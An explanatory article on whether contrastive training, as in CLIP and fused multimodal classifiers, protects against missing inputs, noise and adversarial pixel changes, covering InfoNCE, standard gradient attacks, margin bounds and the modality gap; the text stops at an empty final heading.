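# Contrastive learning as a defence against input perturbations in multimodal classifiers

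## Multimodal classifiers, contrastive training and input perturbations

A multimodal classifier is a machine-learning model that labels its input by combining or comparing several kinds of data. Each kind of data, such as images, text, audio or the recorded path of a pen, is called a modality. A video service might sort clips by their frames, soundtrack and title, and a car might use a camera and a laser scanner to recognise a truck. Contrastive training is one way to prepare such models. It adjusts them to place matching inputs from different modalities, such as a photograph and its caption, close together in a shared vector space, and mismatched inputs further apart.

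Multimodal classifiers, like neural networks in general, can assign a different label after a small change to an input, sometimes one too small for a person to notice. Researchers have proposed contrastive training as a full or partial defence. Whether it helps depends on how the classifier uses its modalities and on the type of perturbation.

### Fused and dual-encoder classifiers

The models in this field start with encoders. An encoder is a neural network that turns an input into an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents the input. The vector has 64 numbers in some small models and 512 or more in large ones. The models follow two designs, which differ in what comes after the encoders.

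A fused classifier takes several modalities of the same object and merges them into one prediction. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, write it as

f(x) = h(g₁(x₁), g₂(x₂), …, gₖ(xₖ))

where x₁ to xₖ are the inputs in k modalities, gᵢ is the encoder for modality i, and h is the network that merges the embeddings and outputs a label. The merging can be very simple. McKinzie, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *On Robustness in Multimodal Learning*, average the embeddings of whichever modalities are present and train a classifier on the average. Poklukar, Vasco and colleagues (2022), in *Geometric Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, give the complete set of inputs an encoder of its own, next to one encoder per modality, and send all the outputs through a shared final network. One of their datasets consists of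 handwritten digits, where each example has an image, a sound and a pen trajectory.

A dual-encoder classifier has one encoder for the input, usually an image, and another for text. It compares their embeddings instead of merging them, and chooses the class name whose embedding is closest to the image's. The best-known example is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021).

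The same encoder can be used in either design. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, list two usual ways to use a contrastively trained model: as a feature extractor, with a second classifier trained on its embeddings, or directly as a classifier that matches images to descriptions. At test time, a fused classifier receives several modalities of each new example, whereas CLIP receives only the image and compares it with the same list of class names every time.

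### The InfoNCE loss

The usual contrastive loss is InfoNCE, introduced in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018). It trains a model to pick an item's true partner from a set that also contains wrong ones. Van den Oord and his co-authors wanted embeddings that keep the information two parts of a signal share and drop low-level detail and local noise, which suggests why someone might try the method against perturbed inputs.

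CLIP uses a symmetric version, in which the model picks the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption. For a batch of N pairs the two halves are

L(image→text) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(uᵢ·vᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uᵢ·vⱼ/τ) ]

L(text→image) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(uᵢ·vᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ·vᵢ/τ) ]

and the loss is their average. Here uᵢ is the embedding of image i and vᵢ the embedding of its caption. Both have length 1, so the product uᵢ·vⱼ is the cosine similarity of image i and caption j: it equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The indices i and j run over all N pairs, and log is the natural logarithm. The temperature τ is a positive number that controls how strongly a difference in similarity counts. The fraction in square brackets is a softmax, which converts a row of scores into probabilities that add up to 1.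 Its value is the probability that the model gives to the true partner.

CLIP's batches held 32,768 image-caption pairs, so training compared each image with one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones. Radford and colleagues started the temperature τ at 0.07 and let training adjust it. They capped the multiplier 1/τ at 100 because training became unstable without a cap.

The two-way loss is not specific to images. *RLBind* (2025) gives it as the training objective of LanguageBind, which aligns video, infrared, depth and audio with text. With more than two modalities, the designer must choose which embeddings to align. LanguageBind aligns each of the other modalities with text. McKinzie and colleagues apply the loss to every possible pair of modalities. Poklukar and colleagues use a close relative of InfoNCE to pull each single-modality embedding towards the embedding of the complete set. For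 four modalities, this takes four loss terms, compared with six for the pairwise method.

### A worked batch of three pairs

Take a batch of three photographs, of a dog, a cat and a truck, each with its caption. Suppose that the encoders currently produce these cosine similarities (the numbers are invented):

| | "dog" caption | "cat" caption | "truck" caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photo | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
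| Cat photo | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Truck photo | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Set τ to 0.1. Dividing the first row by 0.1 gives 3.0, 2.0 and 0.5. The exponentials of these are 20.09, 7.39 and 1.65, which add up to 29.12, so the dog photo's probability of going with the dog caption is 20.09/29.12, or 0.690. The same steps for the other rows give:

| | "dog" caption | "cat" caption | "truck" caption |
|---|---|---|---|
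| Dog photo | 0.690 | 0.254 | 0.057 |
| Cat photo | 0.348 | 0.574 | 0.078 |
| Truck photo | 0.044 | 0.073 | 0.883 |

The loss uses only the diagonal entries. The negative logarithms of 0.690, 0.574 and 0.883 are 0.372, 0.555 and 0.124, and their mean, 0.350, is the image-to-text loss. For the text-to-image loss, the softmax runs down the columns of the first table, which gives the true photos probabilities of 0.592, 0.665 and 0.883 and a mean loss of 0.352. The average of the two losses is 0.351. A model that guessed at random would have a loss of log 3, about 1.099.

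The cat photo contributes most to the image-to-text half of the loss because its similarity to its own caption (0.30) is only slightly higher than its similarity to the wrong "dog" caption (0.25). Training can reduce this contribution by raising the first similarity or lowering the second. The loss depends only on differences between similarities, so adding 0.2 to all nine would not change it. A low loss therefore does not require matching embeddings to coincide, and in practice images and texts can occupy separate regions of the shared space, which is known as the modality gap.

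Temperature has a large effect. The dog photo's probability for its own caption would be only 0.373 with τ at 1, barely better than a guess, but 0.99995 with τ at 0.01, the lowest value CLIP's cap allows.

### Zero-shot classification

CLIP can sort images into classes without any training on labelled examples of the task, which is what "zero-shot" means here. The procedure reuses the matching game from training:

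1. Put each class name into a sentence, such as "A photo of a dog."
2. Run every sentence through the text encoder and store the embeddings.
3. Run the image through the image encoder.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between the image embedding and each stored text embedding.
5. Divide the similarities by τ and apply the softmax.
6. Output the class with the highest probability.

With the three captions above as the class sentences, the model would assign the dog photo to "dog" with a probability of 69%. Radford and colleagues point out that each training step resembles this task because it is a classification problem with 32,768 classes, each with one example and a written description instead of a label. They also describe the stored text embeddings as the weights of a linear classifier, which the text encoder generates on demand.

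The wording of the sentences matters because it determines the classifier. A class name alone can be ambiguous. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, uses "crane" for both the machine and the bird. Captions on the internet are also rarely a single word. Putting "A photo of a" before the name raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points over the name alone, and averaging the text embeddings from 80 different templates added another 3.5.

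### Kinds of perturbation

The literature uses "robustness" for resistance to several quite different troubles, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

A missing modality is an input that was present in training but is completely absent at test time, as when a microphone fails. It is the only perturbation on the list that cannot apply to a single-modality model. McKinzie and colleagues formally define it as the case where the test modalities are a strict subset of the training modalities. Poklukar and colleagues set the demanding standard that a model should perform the task equally well whether it receives all modalities or any single one.

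Random noise adds an independent random number to each value of the input. Fernandes (2023), in *Leveraging Deep Unsupervised Models Towards Learning Robust Multimodal Representations*, applies Gaussian noise to one modality at a time and treats it separately from missing inputs and attacks. Image corruptions are a broader family of synthetic changes, such as blur, that imitate changes that can occur naturally. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, note that these corruptions are often plainly visible. The ranking scores a model by its average accuracy across corruption types and severities.

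In a natural distribution shift, the test data are unedited but come from a different source than the training data, such as different cameras, places or ways of collecting pictures.

Rewording text has a different effect in each design. In a fused classifier, the text is part of the example, so changing a word affects only that example. Yang and colleagues, for instance, replace one word per sentence in a sentiment-analysis task. In a zero-shot classifier, rewording the class sentences changes the classifier itself for every image.

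The last kind of perturbation is the worst case, where an attacker searches for the most damaging change below a stated size. Noise and corruption tests instead measure what happens on average.

### Budgets and attacks

The budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. For images, the most common measure is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single value. An ordinary digital image stores each pixel's red, green and blue levels as whole numbers from 0 to 255. When these levels are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, one step is 1/255, about 0.004. A budget of ε = 1/255 lets the attacker move every colour value of every pixel by one step, so a red level of 120 may become 119 or 121, but not 122. RobustBench uses 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small images. It also uses a budget of 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the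 squared changes, which limits the total change rather than the change to each value.

Perturbation limits for different modalities can't be compared because they have no common scale. In their experiments, Yang and colleagues allow changes of up to 8/256 for video frames, 0.8 for audio features and one replaced word for text.

Changing every colour value in an image by one step out of 255 is mostly harmless if the changes are random, but can mislead a classifier if they are coordinated. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explain why with a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the input values. If an attacker moves each value in the direction of its weight's sign, the small effects all add up, whereas the effects of random changes mostly cancel. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If every weight has a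 magnitude of 0.01, a coordinated change of 1/255 shifts the score by 5.9, while a random change of the same size typically shifts it by about 0.015. The ratio between these shifts is the square root of the number of values, in this case 388. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow et al. argue that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), follows directly:

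x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the input, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and L its classification loss, not the contrastive loss used in training. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which to change each input value to raise the loss, and the sign function keeps only that direction. FGSM takes one step of the full size ε.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, it is a loop:

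1. Start from the original input, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Pull back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original or outside the valid range.
5. Return to step 2 until the set number of steps is complete.

With ε at 4/255 and α at 1/255, a colour level of 120 can rise to 124 in four iterations, and step 4 of the loop then keeps it there. Mądry and colleagues restarted the loop from many random points and found that the final losses were close together. They took this as a sign that an attacker who uses only gradients will rarely do much better. The same loop also generates data for adversarial fine-tuning, which defends a model by training it further on inputs perturbed to fool it.

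Both attacks can also be applied to multimodal models. For CLIP, the scores are the similarities between the image and the class sentences, and the attacker changes the image while the text embeddings stay fixed. Suppose an attack on the dog photo in the table lowers its similarity to "dog" from 0.30 to 0.24 and raises its similarity to "cat" from 0.20 to 0.26. The output then changes from 69% dog to 52% cat. For a fused classifier, Yang and colleagues define a single-source attack, in which the attacker looks for the worst change to one modality and leaves the others intact. Text needs a different search because the attacker can only replace a word with another word, not shift it slightly.

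*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a stronger standard set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. The third searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, works without access to the model's internals. The attacks run in sequence, each on the inputs where the previous ones failed. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published defences with AutoAttack and, in all but two cases, measured lower robustness than the original papers had reported.

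One cause of such overestimates, relevant to CLIP, is a vanishing gradient. When the softmax gives the right class a probability of almost exactly 1, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss shrinks towards zero, leaving PGD too little gradient to follow. In one CIFAR-10 model, the gradient vanished for almost every input value until Croce and Hein divided the scores by a constant. CLIP multiplies its similarities by as much as 100 before the softmax, so anyone who tests it with plain PGD has reason to check for the same fault. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum. A thorough test of a new defence also includes an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of that defence.

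### Clean and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged test inputs that a model labels correctly. Robust accuracy, as Croce and colleagues define it, is the share that it labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Computing this exactly is infeasible for large networks, so researchers run an attack and count the inputs that the model still labels correctly. If a model labels 800 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack makes it mislabel 500 of those 800, its clean accuracy is 80% and its robust accuracy under that attack is 30%. A robust accuracy measured this way is always an upper bound, because a better attack might make the model mislabel some of the remaining 300. The measurement means little without the name of the attack and the size of the budget.

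Bunzel (2026) observes in *VanillaBench* that papers on robust models usually report the defended model's clean and robust accuracy but rarely the clean accuracy of an ordinary, undefended model. Without that baseline, a reader cannot tell whether a defended model with 84% clean accuracy lost two points or ten to the defence, which matters when deciding whether to deploy it.

### The redundancy claim

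The case for contrastive training as a defence rests on redundancy. If an image, a sound and a pen trajectory all indicate the digit seven, and training has aligned their embeddings, then a small change to the image should matter less because the other two still indicate seven. Yang and colleagues write that, ideally, a fused classifier with redundant inputs should be able to ignore a disturbance in one of them and predict correctly from the rest. Fernandes says the same should hold "in theory".

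Not everyone believes that multimodal models are robust. An extra input provides more evidence, but it can also be attacked. *On Adversarial Robustness of Large-scale Audio Visual Learning* (2022) calls the general belief in multimodal robustness a "vague notion" that may not hold under a deliberate attack. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (2025) starts from the opposite premise, that dependence between modalities makes a model easier to attack.

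The claim has to take a different form for CLIP, because no second modality accompanies the image at test time to correct for perturbed pixels, and the class sentences carry no information about the particular image. Any protection must therefore come from what the image encoder learned from captions during training.

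## Why alignment might reduce sensitivity, and what the loss leaves free

CLIP's image encoder resists a change to the pixels if it gives the altered image nearly the same embedding as the original. Training on captions gives one reason to expect this. A caption such as "a dog on a beach" describes the main contents of the photograph but not the grain of the camera sensor or the exact angle of the light, so encoding the grain doesn't help the model pick the right caption the way encoding the dog does.

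### Shared content and private detail

Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, turned this intuition into a theorem. They assume that hidden factors generate each image-text pair. Content factors are identical in the image and the text, style factors are related but may differ, and modality-specific factors, such as background noise, affect only one of the two. They prove that encoders which minimise an idealised contrastive loss, with unlimited wrong partners, keep the content and discard everything else. The embedding may scramble the content factors, but it still determines all of them. The proof requires that the factors vary continuously and that the embeddings have exactly as many dimensions as there are content factors.

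In simulations that met most of these conditions, the embeddings predicted 95% to 100% of the variance in the content and none of the variance in the modality-specific factors. Daunhawer and colleagues then trained encoders on rendered scenes of a coloured object under a spotlight, each paired with a text that named the object's shape, position and colour. The embeddings captured the object's shape and position well but mostly lacked its rotation, the spotlight's position and the background colour, none of which the text mentioned. They did keep some detail specific to the text, as a small classifier could recover which of five types of phrase the text used 48% to 80% of the time. The object's colour, which image and text shared only loosely, also stayed in the embedding when there were dimensions to spare. CLIP's embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and no rule limits them to content.

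*Aligned, yet distinct* (2026) reports that later work extended the theorem to more than two modalities. But every version covers only inputs that the assumed process can generate. An attacker's image is usually one that no camera would produce, so the theorem does not constrain its embedding. An encoder could discard ordinary sensor noise completely and still react strongly to a coordinated pattern of pixel changes, each only one step in 255.

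Experiments with images alone add a reason for doubt. Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, trained image classifiers of identical architecture in three ways and attacked them with AutoAttack at a budget of 1/255. These are their results on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, ordinary loss | 95.4% | 18.6% |
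| Supervised, contrastive loss | 95.5% | 24.3% |
| Self-supervised, contrastive loss | 92.7% | 13.7% |

The self-supervised version has no labels, so it matches two altered copies of the same image and treats every other image as a mismatch. Training therefore pushes apart the embeddings of two different dogs. Gupta and colleagues attribute the model's evenly spread embeddings and narrow margins between classes to these false mismatches. The average distance between images of different classes was 1.19 times the distance within a class, compared with 1.98 times for the supervised contrastive model.

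CLIP's loss also produces false mismatches, because it pushes two dog photographs in the same batch away from each other's captions. But it also pulls both photographs towards texts that mention dogs, which the image-only method cannot do, so the result may not fully apply to CLIP. The result does show that a contrastive loss can help or hurt depending on which pairs count as matching.

### A bound from the margin

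For a dual-encoder classifier, one can work out how far an embedding must move before the label changes. Let f(x) be the image embedding, and let t₁ and t₂ be the embeddings of two class sentences. The model prefers class 1 by the margin

m = f(x)·t₁ − f(x)·t₂ = f(x)·(t₁ − t₂)

A perturbation δ changes the embedding to f(x + δ), and so changes the margin by

[f(x + δ) − f(x)]·(t₁ − t₂)

The product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, so this change is at most ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ · ‖t₁ − t₂‖. What remains is to limit how far the embedding moves. The Lipschitz constant L does this: it is the smallest number for which the embedding never moves by more than L times the size of the input change. For every perturbation within the budget ε, then,

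change in margin ≤ L · ε · ‖t₁ − t₂‖

and class 2 cannot overtake class 1 as long as the right-hand side is below m. With many classes, the same check applies to each rival in turn.

Suppose the margin is 0.05 and the two class sentences are 0.5 apart, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.875. The label is then safe from any embedding shift shorter than 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, an angle of just under six degrees. Whether the shift stays below 0.1 depends on L. At a budget of 1/255 the guarantee needs an L below 25.5, and at 4/255 it needs an L below 6.4. (L must use the same measure of input size as the budget, here the largest change to any colour value.)

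Contrastive training can widen the margin, because class sentences are much like the captions that the model learns to tell apart. But InfoNCE does not directly limit L, because it depends only on the embeddings of the images in the batch. If a copy of one of those images differs by one step in 255, its embedding has no effect on the loss unless the copy is also in the batch. Training may even increase L. For any two images, L is at least the distance between their embeddings divided by the distance between the images, so moving similar-looking photographs far apart in the shared space forces L to be large.

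In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks designed to have a known L, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) give the general form of this guarantee. Dividing a model's margin by its Lipschitz constant, with a small correction for the norm, gives a radius within which no perturbation can change the label. They point out that most ordinary networks have a finite but unknown constant after training. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a valid upper limit, but it is usually so high that the guaranteed radius is tiny. Their statement that a constant exists excludes attention layers, which many of CLIP's image encoders contain. *Certified Robust Models with Slack Control and Large Lipschitz Constants* (2023) adds that training with cross-entropy losses, which include InfoNCE, does not guarantee margins and leaves L large. Some losses, including the one in *Robust CLIP* (2024), directly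 limit how far the embedding moves, but they need attacked images during training.

The sensitivity is known exactly on the text side. *How Much Data Is Enough?* (2025) notes that a CLIP-style score is linear in the embedding of the class sentence, with a Lipschitz constant equal to the multiplier 1/τ. This multiplier does not affect which label the model predicts, because it scales the margin and the effect of any perturbation equally. Lowering the temperature τ of a trained model therefore makes its predictions more confident but just as easy to overturn.

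The bound describes the worst case, where the embedding moves straight towards the rival class. As with pixels, random changes have far less effect than coordinated ones. In a 512-dimensional space, a shift of length 0.1 in a random direction typically changes the margin in the example by about 0.002, while a shift of the same length in the worst direction changes it by 0.05.

### How training leaves a modality gap

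The loss also allows image and text embeddings to occupy separate regions. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) were the first to describe this separation, called the modality gap, in *Mind the Gap*. They embedded 5,000 captioned photographs with CLIP, which places each embedding on a sphere of radius 1, and measured a distance of 0.82 between the average image embedding and the average caption embedding.

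Part of the gap exists before training. Liang and colleagues showed that a network with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone. In one untrained image network, the average cosine similarity between any two embeddings was 0.99. Encoders with different random weights have different cones, and training does not bring them together. In a small CLIP model, the gap grew from 1.19 before training to 1.30 after it. When Liang and colleagues cut the initial gap to 0.04 by rotating the text embeddings onto the image embeddings, training widened it again to 0.75.

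Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, offer a mechanism for the persistence of the gap. Perfect alignment gives the lowest possible loss, but an embedding only has to be closer to its partner than to anything else for the loss to be almost zero. The gradient is almost zero there too, so training stops wherever it first reaches such an arrangement. To see why that arrangement usually includes a gap, take a text embedding yᵢ whose partner is the image embedding xᵢ. Gradient descent moves yᵢ in the direction

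(xᵢ − yᵢ) − Σₖ wₖᵢ (xₖ − yᵢ)

The first term pulls yᵢ towards its partner, and the sum pushes it away from all the images. Each weight wₖᵢ is the average of the softmax probabilities of text i given image k and of image k given text i. The weights add up to (1 + Sᵢ)/2, where Sᵢ is the total probability that text i receives from all the images. If Sᵢ is above 1, the push is stronger than the pull.

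Training then goes through two stages. It starts with two tight clusters, far apart. Texts on the near side of their cluster are slightly closer to every image, so their Sᵢ is above 1 and they move away from the images, while texts on the far side have an Sᵢ below 1 and move toward them. Both clusters flatten along the line that joins them, as Chowers and colleagues state in Theorem 3.1.

Once the clusters are flat, every image is equally far from every text in the direction of the gap. If each Sᵢ also equals 1, pull and push cancel in that direction and the gap stops changing, while training still aligns the pairs in all other directions. Theorem 3.2 shows that the process ends with one constant gap vector, at right angles to all the variation within each modality. In simulations, the values of Sᵢ approached 1 during training.

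This account explains how an initial gap survives, but it probably doesn't explain every gap. In simulations by Chowers and colleagues, free-moving points that started without a gap never developed one, but networks can. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, trained two encoders with identical starting weights on two altered views of the same handwritten digits. The embeddings overlapped at first, but at a temperature of 0.01 they separated immediately. Mager and colleagues conclude that InfoNCE creates a gap at low temperature because moving the two modalities apart is an easy way to reduce the similarity of wrong pairs. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) also reports a gap after removing the commonly suspected causes, and proposes the name "contrastive gap".

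Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, give a different explanation, based on information. A caption leaves out most of what is in a photograph, and the image encoder cannot predict which details it will mention, so the pairs cannot align fully. Chowers and colleagues object that in the simplest such case, two images with the same caption, the loss is still lowest when all three embeddings coincide, but that case is too small to settle the matter. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other possible causes, including mismatched pairs and insufficient training. The experiments agree most about temperature. Liang and colleagues, Mager and colleagues, and Chowers and colleagues all found that a high temperature shrinks or closes the gap.

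### How the gap affects robustness to noise

The link to robustness depends on the direction of the gap, not its origin. Chowers and colleagues assume that the gap vector g is at right angles to the difference between any embedding and the average of its modality, which they call the global orthogonality assumption. They measured these angles in several models and datasets and found cosines close to 0.

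They define robustness as the probability that an image keeps the same nearest caption after random noise is added to the caption embeddings. Theorem 3.4 states that, under the orthogonality assumption, moving the image embedding towards the caption embeddings by the gap vector increases this probability. The noise must have zero mean and be equally strong in all directions.

The proof uses positions measured from the midpoint between two captions, t₁ and t₂, and the difference w = t₁ − t₂. An image at y is closer to t₁ if w·y is positive. Noise on the captions turns w into w + η, so the image keeps its label if w·y + η·y is still positive. The random term η·y has zero mean and a variance proportional to ‖y‖². Moving the image along g shortens y, which shrinks the noise term, but leaves the margin w·y unchanged because g is perpendicular to w.

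An example in the plane shows the effect. Caption A is at (−0.5, 0), caption B is at (0.5, 0), and an image is at (0.05, h), where h is the size of the gap. The image is slightly closer to B for any h. Now suppose noise moves caption B down to (0.5, −0.1).

| | Distance to A | Distance to B before noise | Distance to B after noise | Label after noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 0.8 | 0.971 | 0.918 | 1.006 | A |
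| h = 0.2 | 0.585 | 0.492 | 0.541 | B |

The noise tilts the boundary between the two captions, and the effect of the tilt grows further out. Here the label flips for any h above 0.45. If the two captions shared the movement equally, with A moving up by 0.05 and B down by 0.05, their midpoint would stay in place, as the theorem requires, and the label would flip for any h above 0.5.

The theorem does not cover noise on the image embedding, and the advantage disappears for that kind of noise. In the example, the image has to move 0.05 to the left to change its label, whether h is 0.8 or 0.2. The bound above gives the same result, because moving both captions by the same vector leaves t₁ − t₂ unchanged, so the margin and the shift needed to overcome it don't change either.

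The theorem describes worst-case pixel changes even less well, because they act through the image encoder, whose L is unknown, and the attacker chooses their direction. *GapAttack* (Sawai and Zhou, 2026) varied where attacked images landed along the line between the two modalities. At the large budget of 32/255, every variant made CLIP output the attacker's chosen class at least 99.7% of the time. In some experiments with fused classifiers, keeping the modalities separate protected better against attacks than having them close together.

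### Closing the gap by projection

Under the orthogonality assumption, Theorem 3.5 rules out any loss of clean accuracy in exchange for robustness. If every caption moves by the same vector, and that vector is orthogonal to all differences between captions, the squared distance from a given image to each caption changes by the same amount. The nearest caption therefore stays the nearest, and no prediction changes.

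In real models the gap vector is only approximately orthogonal, so Chowers and colleagues correct it first:

1. Embed the class sentences and the images, and compute the gap g between the two averages.
2. Find the principal components of the class-sentence embeddings, the directions in which they vary, and collect them in a matrix V.
3. Remove from g everything that lies in those directions: g′ = g − VVᵀg.
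4. Move all the class sentences towards the images by g′.
5. Classify each image by its nearest class sentence, as before.

The procedure needs no retraining, but with many classes it may have few free directions to move along. Ten class sentences vary in at most nine directions, which leaves most of a 512-dimensional space free. A thousand sentences can vary in all 512, and then g′ is zero. For such cases Chowers and colleagues ignore the directions in which the sentences vary least. This closes more of the gap but no longer guarantees unchanged accuracy. With a threshold of 5% of the variance, robustness rose by up to about 10% and accuracy fell by less than 1% in tests on ImageNet and on retrieval of captioned photographs.

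The main tests added Gaussian noise to the text embeddings, with 100 random draws per setting. They covered several CLIP-style models on zero-shot classification and on A-OKVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about images. Robustness rose steadily as the gap closed and fell when Chowers and colleagues widened it, while accuracy on clean inputs stayed level. Other kinds of independent noise gave the same pattern on CIFAR-10. These results confirm the theorem under conditions chosen to match it. The noise was also strong. With a standard deviation of 0.025 per value, as in the CIFAR-10 tests, a 512-dimensional noise vector has a typical length of 0.57, more than half that of the embedding.

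Quantization is a more practical case, since systems that store many embeddings often round their values to a small number of levels to save space. Chowers and colleagues divided the range from −3 to 3 into equal intervals and rounded both the image and the text embeddings. Closing the gap first made the predictions much more stable. Rounding errors do not always average to zero, and the best results came from minimising the gap measured after rounding. The test is harsher than necessary, because every value in a vector of length 1 lies between −1 and 1, so at least two thirds of the levels go unused.

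Rewording is the perturbation that CLIP users are most likely to meet, and it fits the theory worst. Changing the template for the class sentences can lower a model's accuracy by more than 6%. Chowers and colleagues compared over 400 templates and found that a new template shifts all the class sentences in a similar way, so the noise is strongly correlated and its mean is not zero. The shift also lies almost entirely within the directions in which texts already vary.

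A test of rewording on A-OKVQA replaced the correct answer with another accepted answer and drew new wrong answers at random. Accuracy on these altered questions rose as the gap closed, while accuracy on the original questions did not change. The gain is hard to explain because, by the logic of Theorem 3.5, moving the texts at right angles to their own variation cannot change a prediction if the reworded texts vary only in the same directions as the originals. The improvement must come from whatever small part of the rewording falls outside those directions. Random wrong answers are not rewordings, so the test measures accuracy on new answer sets as much as stability under paraphrase.

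### Does the gap affect clean accuracy?

According to Theorem 3.5, closing the gap should not change clean accuracy, but experiments have found gains, losses and no change. Liang and colleagues moved CLIP's image and text embeddings along the raw gap vector, without a projection. Accuracy was highest with a larger gap on CIFAR-10 (90.8%, up from 90.1%) and with a smaller gap on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images (56.5%, up from 54.1%). They reported the best shift for each dataset, which makes small gains likely in either direction.

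Schrodi and colleagues compared 98 models and found that those with larger modality gaps were, if anything, slightly more accurate. Model size and embedding size were more strongly associated with accuracy, and after controlling for such factors, smaller gaps were associated with better performance. A correlation across trained models cannot show how closing the gap would affect any one of them. When they tried to close it by deleting the few dimensions that separate images from texts, accuracy dropped sharply and recovered only in part.

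Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, explain much of the disagreement. Moving the embeddings along the raw gap vector g by a strength α adds −α g·t to the score of the class whose sentence has the embedding t. This term differs between classes because g is not exactly orthogonal to the differences between the class sentences' embeddings, so the shift favours classes with a larger term. As α increased, accuracy across ten datasets rose slightly and then fell. At the worst setting, 33,804 correct predictions became wrong, and on average 67% of them moved to just five classes per dataset. Subtracting the unequal term from the scores restored part of the lost accuracy in most datasets. The projection used by Chowers and colleagues removes the same term in advance, which is why their accuracy stayed level where a raw shift reduced it.

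The effect of reducing the modality gap also depends on the task. Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues (2026) found in *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* that reducing the gap barely affected retrieval, which depends only on which item ranks first, but clearly improved clustering, which depends on absolute distances. Zero-shot classification is also a ranking task, so reducing the gap may have little effect on it.

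Retraining can do more than a shift because it changes the arrangement of the embeddings as well as their position. Mager and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with a modified loss that also draws negative examples from the same modality, so that moving the modalities apart no longer lowers the loss. The gap between the modalities shrank, and zero-shot accuracy was higher than with ordinary InfoNCE on all four benchmarks. Raising the temperature of InfoNCE did not produce the same improvement.

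## Missing and noisy inputs in fused classifiers

Missing inputs are easier to train for than small pixel changes. An example with three modalities has only six incomplete versions, so a model can embed some or all of them during training and compare them with the complete example.

### Aligning partial inputs with the complete input

Geometric Multimodal Contrastive learning (GMC), developed by Poklukar and colleagues, uses one encoder for each modality, another for the complete input, and a shared final network. Its loss compares each modality separately with the complete input.

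Let uᵢ be the embedding of example i from modality m alone, and cᵢ the embedding of the complete example. Let s(a, b) = exp(cos(a, b)/τ), where cos is the cosine similarity and τ the temperature. The loss for example i is

ℓₘ(i) = −log [ s(uᵢ, cᵢ) / Ω(uᵢ) ] − log [ s(cᵢ, uᵢ) / Ω(cᵢ) ]

with the denominators

Ω(uᵢ) = Σⱼ s(uᵢ, cⱼ) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ s(uᵢ, uⱼ)

Ω(cᵢ) = Σⱼ s(cᵢ, uⱼ) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ s(cᵢ, cⱼ)

and the total loss adds up ℓₘ(i) over all examples and modalities. The first sum in each denominator also appears in CLIP's loss. The second adds wrong partners of the same kind, so that the image of one digit must differ from the images of other digits as well. Mager and colleagues later used such negatives to shrink CLIP's modality gap.

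In the digit experiments, Poklukar and colleagues then train the classifier on complete embeddings only and, at test time, give it whichever embedding is available. Its prediction stays the same if the partial embedding u is close enough to the complete embedding c. As in the margin bound for CLIP, if a linear classifier's weights for two classes differ by w, replacing c with u changes the margin between those classes by at most ‖w‖·‖u − c‖. If both embeddings have length 1 and their cosine similarity is 0.98, they are 0.2 apart. With ‖w‖ = 2, any margin above 0.4 then stays positive when the other inputs are removed.

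The loss directly reduces the angle between u and c, at least on the training examples, but it does not limit how far a pixel change moves an embedding. It can reduce this angle only where the remaining input carries the necessary information. If a recording is too unclear to tell a five from a nine, no training can reliably place its embedding near the right complete embedding.

### Results on handwritten digits

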